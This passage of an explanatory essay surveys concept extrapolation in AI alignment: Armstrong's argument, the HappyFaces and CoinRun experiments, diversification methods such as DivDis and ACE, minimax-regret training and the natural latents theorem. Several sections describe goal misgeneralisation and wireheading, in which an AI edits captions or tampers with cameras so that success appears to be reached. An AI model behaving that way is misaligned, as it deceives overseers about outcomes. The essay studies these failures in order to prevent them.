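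The essay calls this implausible because extending a concept often depends on what people want from it. It describes a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. When a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, the organisers could have put the visitor in either group, and they decided according to their purposes. A machine could not learn those purposes from a set of easy, factual labels.

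A machine that tried to stop before it reached such cases would face the same difficulty. Suppose a robot surgeon can turn a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would be in perfect order, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. If asked only whether the dog is healthy, a machine should refuse to extend the word that far. But it should still call a diamond a diamond after the same operation, because what we value in diamonds survives reflection. To know where to stop, the machine must know what we want from dogs and diamonds. The essay therefore concludes that a machine with both guarantees would need to know our values whether it stopped or carried on, and that it could not have learned them from a narrow set of factual labels.

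The authors did not find a formal proof that such a machine is impossible, and readers found several gaps. If there are infinitely many cases, adding one at a time may make little progress. One reader imagined a classifier of articles that learns to ignore one trailing space, then two, then three, improving forever without learning anything else. The authors agreed that the guarantee might have to cover some percentage of the remaining cases. A guarantee of 99% reliability also lets errors accumulate. If each of the 350 rounds had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of finishing with no mistakes would be about 3%. The authors suggested using several reporters and accepting only the answers they agree on, but that works only if the reporters don't make the same mistakes.

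Others objected that repetition can't add information missing from the labels. The paper accepts this and presents the repetition as evidence that the two guarantees are too strong. It leaves open how much information the labels contain to begin with.

A more serious objection is that the essay changes its subject. It first considers only questions with objective answers, then asks how the oracle could handle cases in which our concepts have to change. If the 1,000 cases exclude mirror-image dogs and everything like them, an oracle for those cases doesn't need any special knowledge of our values. This seems right, but someone has to decide which cases to exclude. People can exclude the cases they have thought of, but a machine extending the concept without help would have to recognise the rest itself, which is the problem of knowing when to stop.

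The authors approved of one reader's proposal to let the machine's confidence fall as it moves away from the labelled cases. Its guesses would then never count for as much as the original labels, and the extension would fade out instead of continuing to the end. Another reader added that a machine needn't resolve every strange case, because it could choose only plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. This works when ordinary plans are good enough, as they are for guarding a diamond. It would be less useful to an AI meant to make people happy if all its most promising plans led to kinds of life that nobody has yet lived.

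## Concept extrapolation put to the test: captioned faces and the CoinRun game

Aligned AI, an Oxford company that Armstrong co-founded with Rebecca Gorman, tested concept extrapolation in two practical settings in 2022 and 2023. One test used captioned photographs and the other used a simple video game called CoinRun. In both, a program learned from examples that fitted two different goals equally well, and then faced cases where the goals conflicted. The tests are therefore mainly about the step Armstrong suspected was hardest, producing the right candidates to choose from.

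### Smiling faces and misleading captions

The photographs, called HappyFaces, show people who are either smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across each picture. In the labelled pictures, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of face and word. A program may use them for training, but it isn't told which combination each picture shows. A validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers, and the company held back a similar set for a final test.

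Suppose a program trained on the labelled pictures is shown a frowning face captioned "HAPPY". The company's announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, points out that the right label is "sad" if the programmers wanted to recognise emotions, but "happy" if they wanted to extract text from images. The program therefore has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text, and a person can choose between them by labelling a single picture on which they disagree. That label also determines how to classify every other conflicting picture.

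On AXRP, Armstrong described a version of this example as a toy model of wireheading, in which an AI gets its reward by interfering with whatever measures success. An AI rewarded for happy pictures might gain the ability to edit the captions. It could then write "HAPPY" on a frowning face, and its original reward would not determine whether that counted as a happy picture.

A picture is "cross type" if the face and the word conflict, and a set's mix rate is the proportion of cross-type pictures in it. The fewer cross-type pictures a program needs, the better. One score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right. The other is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

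A program can score 0.75 without separating the two features, because if both of its classifiers rely on the caption, one is always right and the other is right half the time. Aligned AI compared two versions of its own unpublished method with DivDis, a method from Stanford University. The best score at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925, and the best average score was 0.903. These are 70% and about 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

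One reader asked how to stop competitors from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the caption and the other only the face. The suggested answer was to ask them not to, since cropping would rely on their own knowledge of which features mattered. As another reader said, an engineer working on a real product would be right to use that knowledge. But engineers would not have it for a conflict that nobody had foreseen.

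### Why a network stops at one feature

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that fits the labels and ignore the rest, which is called simplicity bias. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), who introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can do well on these X-rays by detecting the drain, but it will then do badly on patients who haven't yet been treated. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a standard training method favours this sort of shortcut in one simple mathematical model.

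Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated an old and probably untrue story about the Pentagon. In the story, researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The Aligned AI team collected pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and a standard image classifier learned to sort them by brightness. The team's method used unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier, which sorted by whether there was a tank. Two pictures, one for each way the classifiers could disagree, were enough to show a person the difference. When a reader asked how the method worked, the team said a paper would follow.

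### Training classifiers to differ

DivDis counters simplicity bias by training several classifiers at once and penalising them for giving related answers. Lee and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. One part of the network processes the picture, and two or more "heads" each give an answer. All the heads have to fit the labelled pictures. Training also uses unlabelled pictures, which might include a cow in a desert, and pushes the heads' answers on them towards statistical independence. One head may then learn to classify by animal and another by background. A person can choose between them by labelling the cow in the desert.

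The training minimises

Σᵢ *L*(*fᵢ*) + *λ*₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *D*(*p*(*ŷᵢ*) ‖ *p*(*y*)).

In the first term, *L*(*fᵢ*) measures how badly head *i* does on the labelled pictures. The second term uses the unlabelled pictures, where *ŷᵢ* is the answer that head *i* gives. It adds up the mutual information between heads, which is the amount that one head's answer reveals about another's:

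*I*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) = *D*(*p*(*ŷᵢ*, *ŷⱼ*) ‖ *p*(*ŷᵢ*)*p*(*ŷⱼ*)).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. In the second term, it compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, *p*(*y*), so that a head can't satisfy the second term by classifying every unlabelled picture as a cow. The researcher chooses the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂.

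Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well. A head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would disagree with it completely, but both would use the same feature.

In one test, each picture paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 in the labelled set came with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the vehicle was the feature that mattered. When the combinations changed, earlier methods did no better than guessing, while Lee and colleagues got more than 75% right with DivDis. Another test used land birds and waterbirds, and the labelled pictures showed them only against their usual backgrounds. On the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, DivDis got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 extra labels to choose a head, but in some experiments one was enough.

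### The right amount of disagreement

Independence is the right target only if the features are independent in the unlabelled pictures. In HappyFaces, with equal numbers of smiles and frowns, the caption is independent of the face at a mix rate of 50%, so the correct pair of classifiers incurs no penalty. At a mix rate of 10%, the caption matches the face nine times out of ten. The correct pair then has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two identical classifiers, so the penalty pushes the classifiers away from the right answer.

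*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found this weakness in an independent test. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that pushes classifiers to disagree on every unlabelled picture. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. Away from those values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and training more classifiers didn't make up the loss.

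The type of network mattered too, and in one experiment with D-BAT, the better type depended on the unlabelled pictures. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled pictures the same and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, a simple network got 89% right and a more elaborate one 57%. With the other, the simple network got 55% and the elaborate one 77%.

Benoit and colleagues also proved that variety alone can't guarantee a good candidate. A large network can fit the old pictures while labelling new ones in almost any way, and 100 unlabelled pictures with two possible labels allow more than 10³⁰ labellings. Even 199 classifiers, any two of which agree on at most half of the 100 pictures, could all do no better than chance. When diversification succeeds, it does so partly because some features are much easier for the network to learn than others. This simplicity bias leads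 the network to miss the second feature at first, but it also helps explain why the second candidate is something like "truck" rather than an arbitrary labelling.

### Which features come apart

Armstrong explained on AXRP that working with pictures had taught him how many different features can fit the same labels. In his example, each picture shows either a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", or a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also fit the labels using the upper left curve of the top zero, or any of hundreds of other pieces.

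If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the two useful candidates are the ones people expect, the top digit and the bottom digit. If they instead include digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, the useful candidates are the left side and the right side. So the unlabelled data determine which features must be separated and which can stay together. Armstrong thinks an agent's new world model could play the same role.

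This suggests an answer to a problem Armstrong's theory left open. An old goal has endless possible extensions, and an agent can't consider them all, but it can limit itself to those that differ in situations it has met or can predict. The diamond machine, for example, doesn't need to consider carbon-14 until its model includes isotopes. But this means that whoever collects the unlabelled data influences which candidates the agent considers. If the intended feature and its rival never conflict in the unlabelled pictures, the method can't separate them.

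*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a similar result for a different approach, which uses labelled data from several environments to find a feature that predicts the label in all of them. If the misleading feature does not vary between environments in a way that distinguishes it from the intended one, even unlimited data may fail to identify the intended feature. The paper also shows that even with enough data, finding the feature may take too much computation to be practical.

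### Robustness, clustering or something new

A reader of the HappyFaces announcement doubted that concept extrapolation was a new problem. The company's definition sounded to the reader like robustness to a change of data, a familiar problem in AI safety. Researchers had already proposed that an AI handle it by noticing unfamiliar inputs and asking for help. The benchmark looked to the reader more like clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and find the two that also appear in the labelled set. If those are A (happy) and B (sad), and the others are C and D, one classifier would count A and C as happy, and the other A and D. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, because the first step ignores the labels, but thought a better clustering algorithm might.

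The company replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of something that would happen after training. Knowledgeable engineers would build and monitor a system, and an automatic method would help them notice when its features had splintered and correct it. The reader agreed that this was a good framing.

The reply explains what the method is for, but the reader still seems right about how it works. A later paper on Aligned AI's algorithm assumes that human concepts have boundaries in regions with few examples, as clustering methods commonly do. This is reasonable for smiles and captions, since few faces are halfway between them, but less so for a question like whether an embryo is a person, where the intermediate cases are the difficulty. Unlike ordinary clustering, or a system that only asks for the label of one strange picture, the benchmark does add a separate step in which a person says what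 the labels were for.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game where a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. Researchers at OpenAI created it to test whether agents could cope with unfamiliar levels. In the original version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained on these levels learns to go right. If someone moves the coin, the agent often runs past it.

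This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it formally, using notation from earlier work by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. Let *R* be the intended reward, *E* the training levels, *E*′ the new levels, and *π* the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Let *π*ᴿ be a policy that earns as much of the reward *R* as possible. The agent misgeneralises if there is another reward, *R*′, such that

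*π* ≈ *π*ᴿ′ ≈ *π*ᴿ on *E*, but *π* ≈ *π*ᴿ′ ≉ *π*ᴿ on *E*′.

In CoinRun, *R* is 1 for collecting the coin and *R*′ is 1 for reaching the right-hand end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to distinguish this problem from goal misspecification, in which the reward is wrong. The reward in CoinRun is correct, because the agent gets it only for collecting the coin.

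Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. For comparison, they tested a policy that always moved right and jumped at random.

The company's own agent used its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After the usual training, the agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards, mostly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at two images, each scored highly by a different candidate, and picked the one with the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen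 candidate as its reward. A cautious version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The agents' behaviour suggests that their goals differed. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left, out of the monsters' reach, while the ACE agent went straight to the coin before the monsters got near.

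### How much the scores show

With 50,000 levels, the sampling error in each score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so luck in the choice of levels does not explain the differences. However, Armstrong and colleagues report one score for each kind of agent, and repeated training runs might vary by much more than 0.2 points, so the same method might not score close to 71.70% again.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They are comparing margins over the policy that always moves right, which were 16.20 percentage points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard one. This is a sensible way to discount coins that an agent runs into by accident. But the proportion of levels in which the agent got the coin rose by only about a fifth, from 59.13% to 71.70%, and the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of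 levels. It may have failed because it didn't recognise the coin as its goal, or because it fell into the lava on the way. An agent trained with real rewards on levels with scattered coins would have shown how high a score was possible, but the paper does not include one.

The comparison is also uneven because the ACE agent explored and trained in the new levels and the standard agent did not. Extra practice at jumping probably explains little of the gap, since 100,000 steps is only 0.05% of the training both agents had already done. ACE's bigger advantage was seeing levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. The method requires such levels, so the advantage is legitimate, but the standard agent had no opportunity to use them. A fairer comparison would have been with another method that could also use them, such as a version of DivDis adapted to the game.

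A person chose the agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent will eventually be able to choose for itself, but nothing in its rewards favours the coin over the right-hand end, so it would need some other source of information about what its designers wanted to choose correctly without help. One bit of human input was enough only because one of the two candidate goals was already right. The cautious agent is therefore stronger evidence for ACE on its own, and it still beat a policy of always moving right by more than twice the standard agent's margin.

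In the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) describes ACE as testing which objective best accounts for the new data, and leaves out the human choice. According to the article, the software in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had learned to recognise crosswalks instead of people. Such a car would have to find the right concept the first time it encountered someone crossing outside a crosswalk, whereas ACE needed 50 levels. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many, and that the company was aiming for none.

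The new levels also contain the same kinds of things as the old ones. The coin has moved, so the agent is in unfamiliar surroundings, but it hasn't had to revise its ontology. Success in CoinRun is evidence that a program can separate two familiar features that used to occur together, but only weak evidence about the thermostat that learns quantum mechanics, where the features themselves disappear.

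### The published version of ACE

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it produced its candidates, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for classifying images and text, and includes a note that a patent was pending. Aligned AI partly funded the work.

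The published method trains the heads to disagree on selected pictures rather than to be independent. The user sets a lower limit on the mix rate, say 10%. From 1,000 unlabelled pictures, the program would then choose the 50 most likely to be called sad by the first head and happy by the second, and the 50 most likely to be called the reverse. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently, and repeats the selection as the heads change. It does not train them to disagree about the other 900 pictures.

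Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of classifiers gets the best possible score from ACE whenever the limits are no higher than the true rates of each kind of disagreement. With DivDis and D-BAT, the correct pair gets the best possible score at only one mix rate. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct pair, since other pairs may score equally well. In experiments on six datasets, ACE with a limit of 50% beat the other methods at mix rates of 50% or more but did badly below that. A limit of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10% and got worse as the mix rate rose. The user therefore still needs a fair idea of how often the features conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate this without labels, but they used knowledge of the right answers to set its threshold.

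They also tried ACE on a problem like the one about the diamond in the vault. A small language model learned from trusted cases, in which the measurements were accurate, and then had to detect cases in which someone had tampered with the measurements to make the diamond appear safe. ACE came within 1% of the best existing method on this task without using the untrusted measurements. Nobody had to choose between the two candidates. Nobody tampers when the diamond is safe, so wherever the candidates disagree, the one that answers "not safe" must be right. This result is promising, but few conflicts between values have a structure that determines the right answer.

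Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. Benoit and colleagues had already shown that variety alone does not rule this out. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) instead tries to make a network learn more features from the labelled data it already has. Its first method failed on larger image networks. A related method worked substantially better than earlier ones on those networks, but language modelling proved too difficult for the methods' assumptions to hold.

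### Preventing the mistake in training

If designers can foresee that the coin might move, they may not need concept extrapolation. Langosco and colleagues prevented the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues cite this result and ask what happens when such levels are even rarer.

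In one game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, and going to the corner anyway loses at most 1 unit of reward. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may well stop with that mouse. They proved that ordinary training allows this kind of failure whenever the levels that differ from the usual pattern are rare enough.

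Their remedy is to judge an agent by its worst level. An agent's regret in a level *θ* is the difference between the best possible expected reward there and the agent's own, *V*(*π*; *θ*). The training looks for the policy that minimises

max over *θ* of [ max over *π*′ of *V*(*π*′; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*) ].

A second program searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program keeps supplying mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum is also close to the best for the true goal, no matter how the mix of levels later changes.

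In the cheese game, ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to have the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The most advanced combination worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible reward in each level. When a similar method had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated game with keys and chests.

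This approach also requires a reliable reward in the odd levels, which HappyFaces and the ACE experiment don't provide. It will help a designer who knows what the mouse should do when the cheese moves and needs a way to make sure the mouse learns it, but it can't help someone who hasn't decided whether carbon-14 counts as diamond.

### Predicting the extension and knowing when to ask

Without a reward for the odd cases, how an agent extends its goal depends on its training history. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then gave them mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first. An agent trained on a red cross might have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, though its training had not shown which was correct. The choices were still mostly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the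 scores predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

Agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour. They also kept goals from the first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other features. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model with 57 adjustable numbers that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They used only one type of network and trained each agent once, so larger systems may behave differently. If the method also works for larger systems, designers could predict how a system will extend its goal, though they would still have to decide whether they wanted it to pursue the cross or the red object.

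*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that methods which request labels for a model's least certain cases fail when the training data contain a misleading correlation, because the model can be highly confident and wrong. For example, a HappyFaces classifier that relies on captions would confidently label a frowning face as happy if the caption said "HAPPY". Two classifiers that had learned different features would label that picture differently, and their disagreement is a better reason to ask a person for the label than either classifier's confidence level. To get two such classifiers, though, the designer must already have unlabelled pictures in which the face and the caption conflict.

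## Natural latents: when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A method that chooses among features can succeed only if the right feature exists, so when an agent replaces its ontology, the new model must contain something that corresponds to the old concept. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects that it usually will. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same summaries. For example, a bus company across town needs to know that a football ground is full, but not where each spectator is sitting, and the same would be true of any other mind that had to predict the evening's traffic.

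If the hypothesis is true, human values could be much easier to carry into a new world model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people cared about friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime long before they knew about quantum fields. It describes human values as taking latent variables as inputs, which are variables a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. If every good model of the world has to contain the variables people care about, a goal that refers to them will survive a change of model. The diamond maximiser, for instance, could find its carbon again after each revision of its physics. The essay adds that the machine would have to attach its own goal to the concept, not just track what people mean by it.

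### Alice's variable and Bob's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved part of this mathematically. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same surroundings. Both models cover two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be readings taken in two parts of a room, and both give them the same probabilities:

*P*[*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*ᴬ] = *P*[*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*ᴮ].

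The models can be quite different internally. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ. For example, Alice might treat a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network whose internal quantities have no obvious meaning.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out hers. She has to be certain without looking inside Bob's model. A programmer is in the same position when writing a goal for a machine that will later learn physics nobody has thought of. (De Blanc's method looked for a map between two models that were both already written out.)

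The answer depends on two properties. A variable *mediates* between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common, so that once you know its value, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂:

*P*[*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ] = *P*[*X*₁ | Λ] *P*[*X*₂ | Λ].

The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. A variable is *redundant* if you can work out its value from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can see in any small patch of the bicycle. A natural latent is a variable that is redundant and also mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. You can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the detailed motion of the atoms in one portion barely helps you predict the motion in another portion some distance away.

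Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables mediate. They prove that Alice can then guarantee a translation, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if her variable is also redundant.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Alice can work out Λᴬ from either observation and that Bob's variable, Λᴮ, has a fixed value. Because Λᴮ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. But Alice gets the same value of Λᴬ from either observation, so if two values of Λᴬ were still possible, learning *X*₁ would tell her something about *X*₂. Each value of Λᴮ therefore allows only one value of Λᴬ, which means Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ.

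Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of every mediating variable Bob might use, it must be redundant. *X*₁ mediates, because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Bob's variable could therefore be a copy of *X*₁, so Alice must be able to work hers out from *X*₁. The same argument applies if Bob copies *X*₂.

This proof also shows that the conditions are the most general ones that guarantee translation into every model Bob could have, including models that merely copy the raw data. A concept that fails them may still translate into a particular model. Real learners have limited memory and would seldom copy raw data, so a theorem restricted to more economical models might admit more concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect economical models to contain natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest variable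 that mediates and storing it would help a system with limited capacity.

Few variables in real life meet either condition exactly. Let *ε*_red be the most doubt that either observation alone leaves about Alice's variable, and let *ε*_med be the amount of information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share when you know Bob's. Both are in bits, where one bit is the doubt about the toss of a fair coin. Then the doubt about Λᴬ that remains for someone who knows Λᴮ is limited:

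*H*(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red.

Small failures of the conditions can therefore cause only a small failure of translation, at least on average.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times (*X*₁) and then another 1,000 times (*X*₂). Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's bias.

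Bob's variable mediates perfectly. If you know that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, you can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. Alice's variable is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it exactly, and you can usually infer it from the second. For example, if 600 of the second thousand flips were heads, then heads almost certainly had the majority in the first thousand. Doubt remains only for coins that are close to fair. After a second batch with 510 heads, the chance that heads also led in the first is only about two in three. But most biases are far from a half, so the two batches have different majorities less than 2% of the time, and the average uncertainty about Alice's variable given the second batch is 0.058 bits.

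The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of doubt about Alice's majority. This bound can be halved because only one of the two batches leaves any doubt, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise to show. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but somewhat loose.

Alice's majority is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. Even if you know that both batches were mostly heads, seeing 900 heads in the first makes you expect about 900 in the second. Her concept translates anyway, because the first half of the proof needs only that hers is redundant and that Bob's mediates. A designer who wants a goal to survive a change of model can therefore use a concept that doesn't explain everything two parts of the world have in common, as long as each part separately reveals the concept and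 the new model can explain the connection between them.

It is hard to find a variable that meets both conditions closely, even for a coin. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, and the same should be true of a coin's. But 1,000 flips don't determine a bias exactly, so Alice has to round it. Suppose she divides the possible biases into ten equal ranges. Identifying the range takes 3.3 bits, and either batch leaves about 0.3 bits of doubt, which is fairly good redundancy. However, the two batches also share about 1 bit of information that the range doesn't explain, because both depend on the exact bias within it. Narrower ranges would reduce this unexplained shared information, but each batch would leave more doubt about the range. Longer batches would make the range easier to identify, but would increase the unexplained shared information.

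### Which changes of model the theorem covers

The theorem works best when the new model describes the same things in finer detail. For de Blanc's thermostat, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be readings from two corners of the room. The machine can read the classical temperature off either corner. If the quantum model predicts the same readings and has a variable that accounts for the connection between the corners, that variable determines the old temperature almost exactly. The programmers could know this before anyone had discovered quantum mechanics. But "average energy of motion" and "the reading on which a thermometer settles" agree in an ordinary room, so both translate. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other for a solid near absolute zero.

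A correction changes some predictions, and the theorem applies only where the predictions stay the same. However, *X*₁ and *X*₂ need not include everything the agents observe, so the agents can still disagree about the rest. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that, wherever the present theory predicts correctly, a scientist could use natural latents to check which concepts are likely to survive into later theories. The four-cell and five-cell models of the corridor make the same prediction about what happens when an agent at the right-hand end takes one step away and one step back. Their predictions differ for longer walks, and the value of the extra cell depends on those longer walks. Condensation, a related theory, makes a similar assumption. *Condensation and relevance* describes the theory's aim as showing that agents who agree on certain observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments,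 will also share many abstract concepts.

Even where an old theory works well, it and its successor seldom give exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem requires exact agreement. It allows for error only in mediation and redundancy. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about a family of networks that includes language models and image classifiers. Such a network represents each input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the point's position determines the probability of each output. If two networks always give the same probabilities, then under a mild condition a linear map turns one network's points into the other's. If the probabilities are only very close, there may be no such map, however close they are.

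Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses networks that are nearly certain of the right answer. For example, two image classifiers might almost always assign the correct label, even though one represents cats as similar to dogs and the other represents them as similar to ships. This difference affects which wrong label comes second, but as the classifiers become more confident, the probabilities of all the wrong labels shrink towards zero, so their outputs become almost identical. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that some networks with similarly good results had substantially different representations, though in artificial data wider networks tended to be more alike.

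Even when the valued thing turns out not to exist, the theorem may imply that it has a counterpart in the new model. Suppose that Pärnpuu's medieval machine used "a witch is at work" to explain why two villages fell ill in the same week, and could tell from the state of either village whether a witch was at work. Any later model that makes the same predictions and explains the connection between the villages' illnesses must contain a variable that determines whether "a witch is at work", presumably an infection. This translation doesn't settle whether the machine should fight the infection.

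The theorem is least useful for new kinds of thing, because it bounds average uncertainty, and rare cases barely affect an average. About one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so a translation that got every one of those atoms wrong would add practically nothing to *H*(Λᴬ | Λᴮ). If a machine later learned to manufacture carbon-14 in bulk, the same translation might be wrong about most of what the machine made. The guarantee covers only the world as it was when the two models agreed about it, and a powerful agent's actions may change that world a great deal.

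### Are happiness, personhood and fairness natural latents?

A biological concept like *human being* meets the redundancy standard very well, because a cell from either of someone's hands is enough to identify the species. But cells identify a chimpanzee just as reliably, so the same test can't determine who counts as a *person*.

Happiness leaves more traces than that. Let *X*₁ be someone's facial expressions over a month and *X*₂ what she writes in her diary. Either might show whether she is generally cheerful, and her mood explains much of what they have in common. A machine that modelled people well would probably need a variable like this. But that variable would be whatever connects the outward signs, and people disagree about whether that is what they value. Some would say that a contented woman whose friends all secretly despise her isn't really happy, even though her face and diary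 would be the same if her friends were sincere.

Fairness presents a different problem. How people in a town divide a restaurant bill and how they react to a will both reveal something about their idea of fairness. So there may well be a natural latent here, but it is *what these people consider fair*. In America in 1875, this variable would have reflected the widespread opinion that women should not vote. A goal attached to it would survive many changes in physical theory, but most people today would consider it the wrong goal.

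One can therefore accept the natural abstraction hypothesis for trees but doubt it for fairness. Trees affect birds, shade and the price of timber in ways that any predictor must account for, whatever its goals. Nothing comparable forces a predictor to apply *fair* to one set of cases rather than another, although it will have to model the people who argue about the word. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts, even *tree* and *car*, are more complicated than a single natural latent and are built from several latents that satisfy different conditions. It treats the theorem as a basic tool for studying these structures.

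One reader of the essay noticed a resemblance to wireheading. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the pictures from two cameras pointed at a diamond, "the diamond is there" and "the cameras show a diamond" have the same value as long as nobody tampers with the cameras. They are therefore one variable in the mathematics, and a machine could attach its goal to either.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find the relevant latents. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents. In the example of the die and the neural network, a researcher would have to search the network for internal quantities that mediate between two sets of numbers. If the researcher found them, the theorem would guarantee that they encoded the die's bias, possibly along with other things.

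### Do separately trained networks agree?

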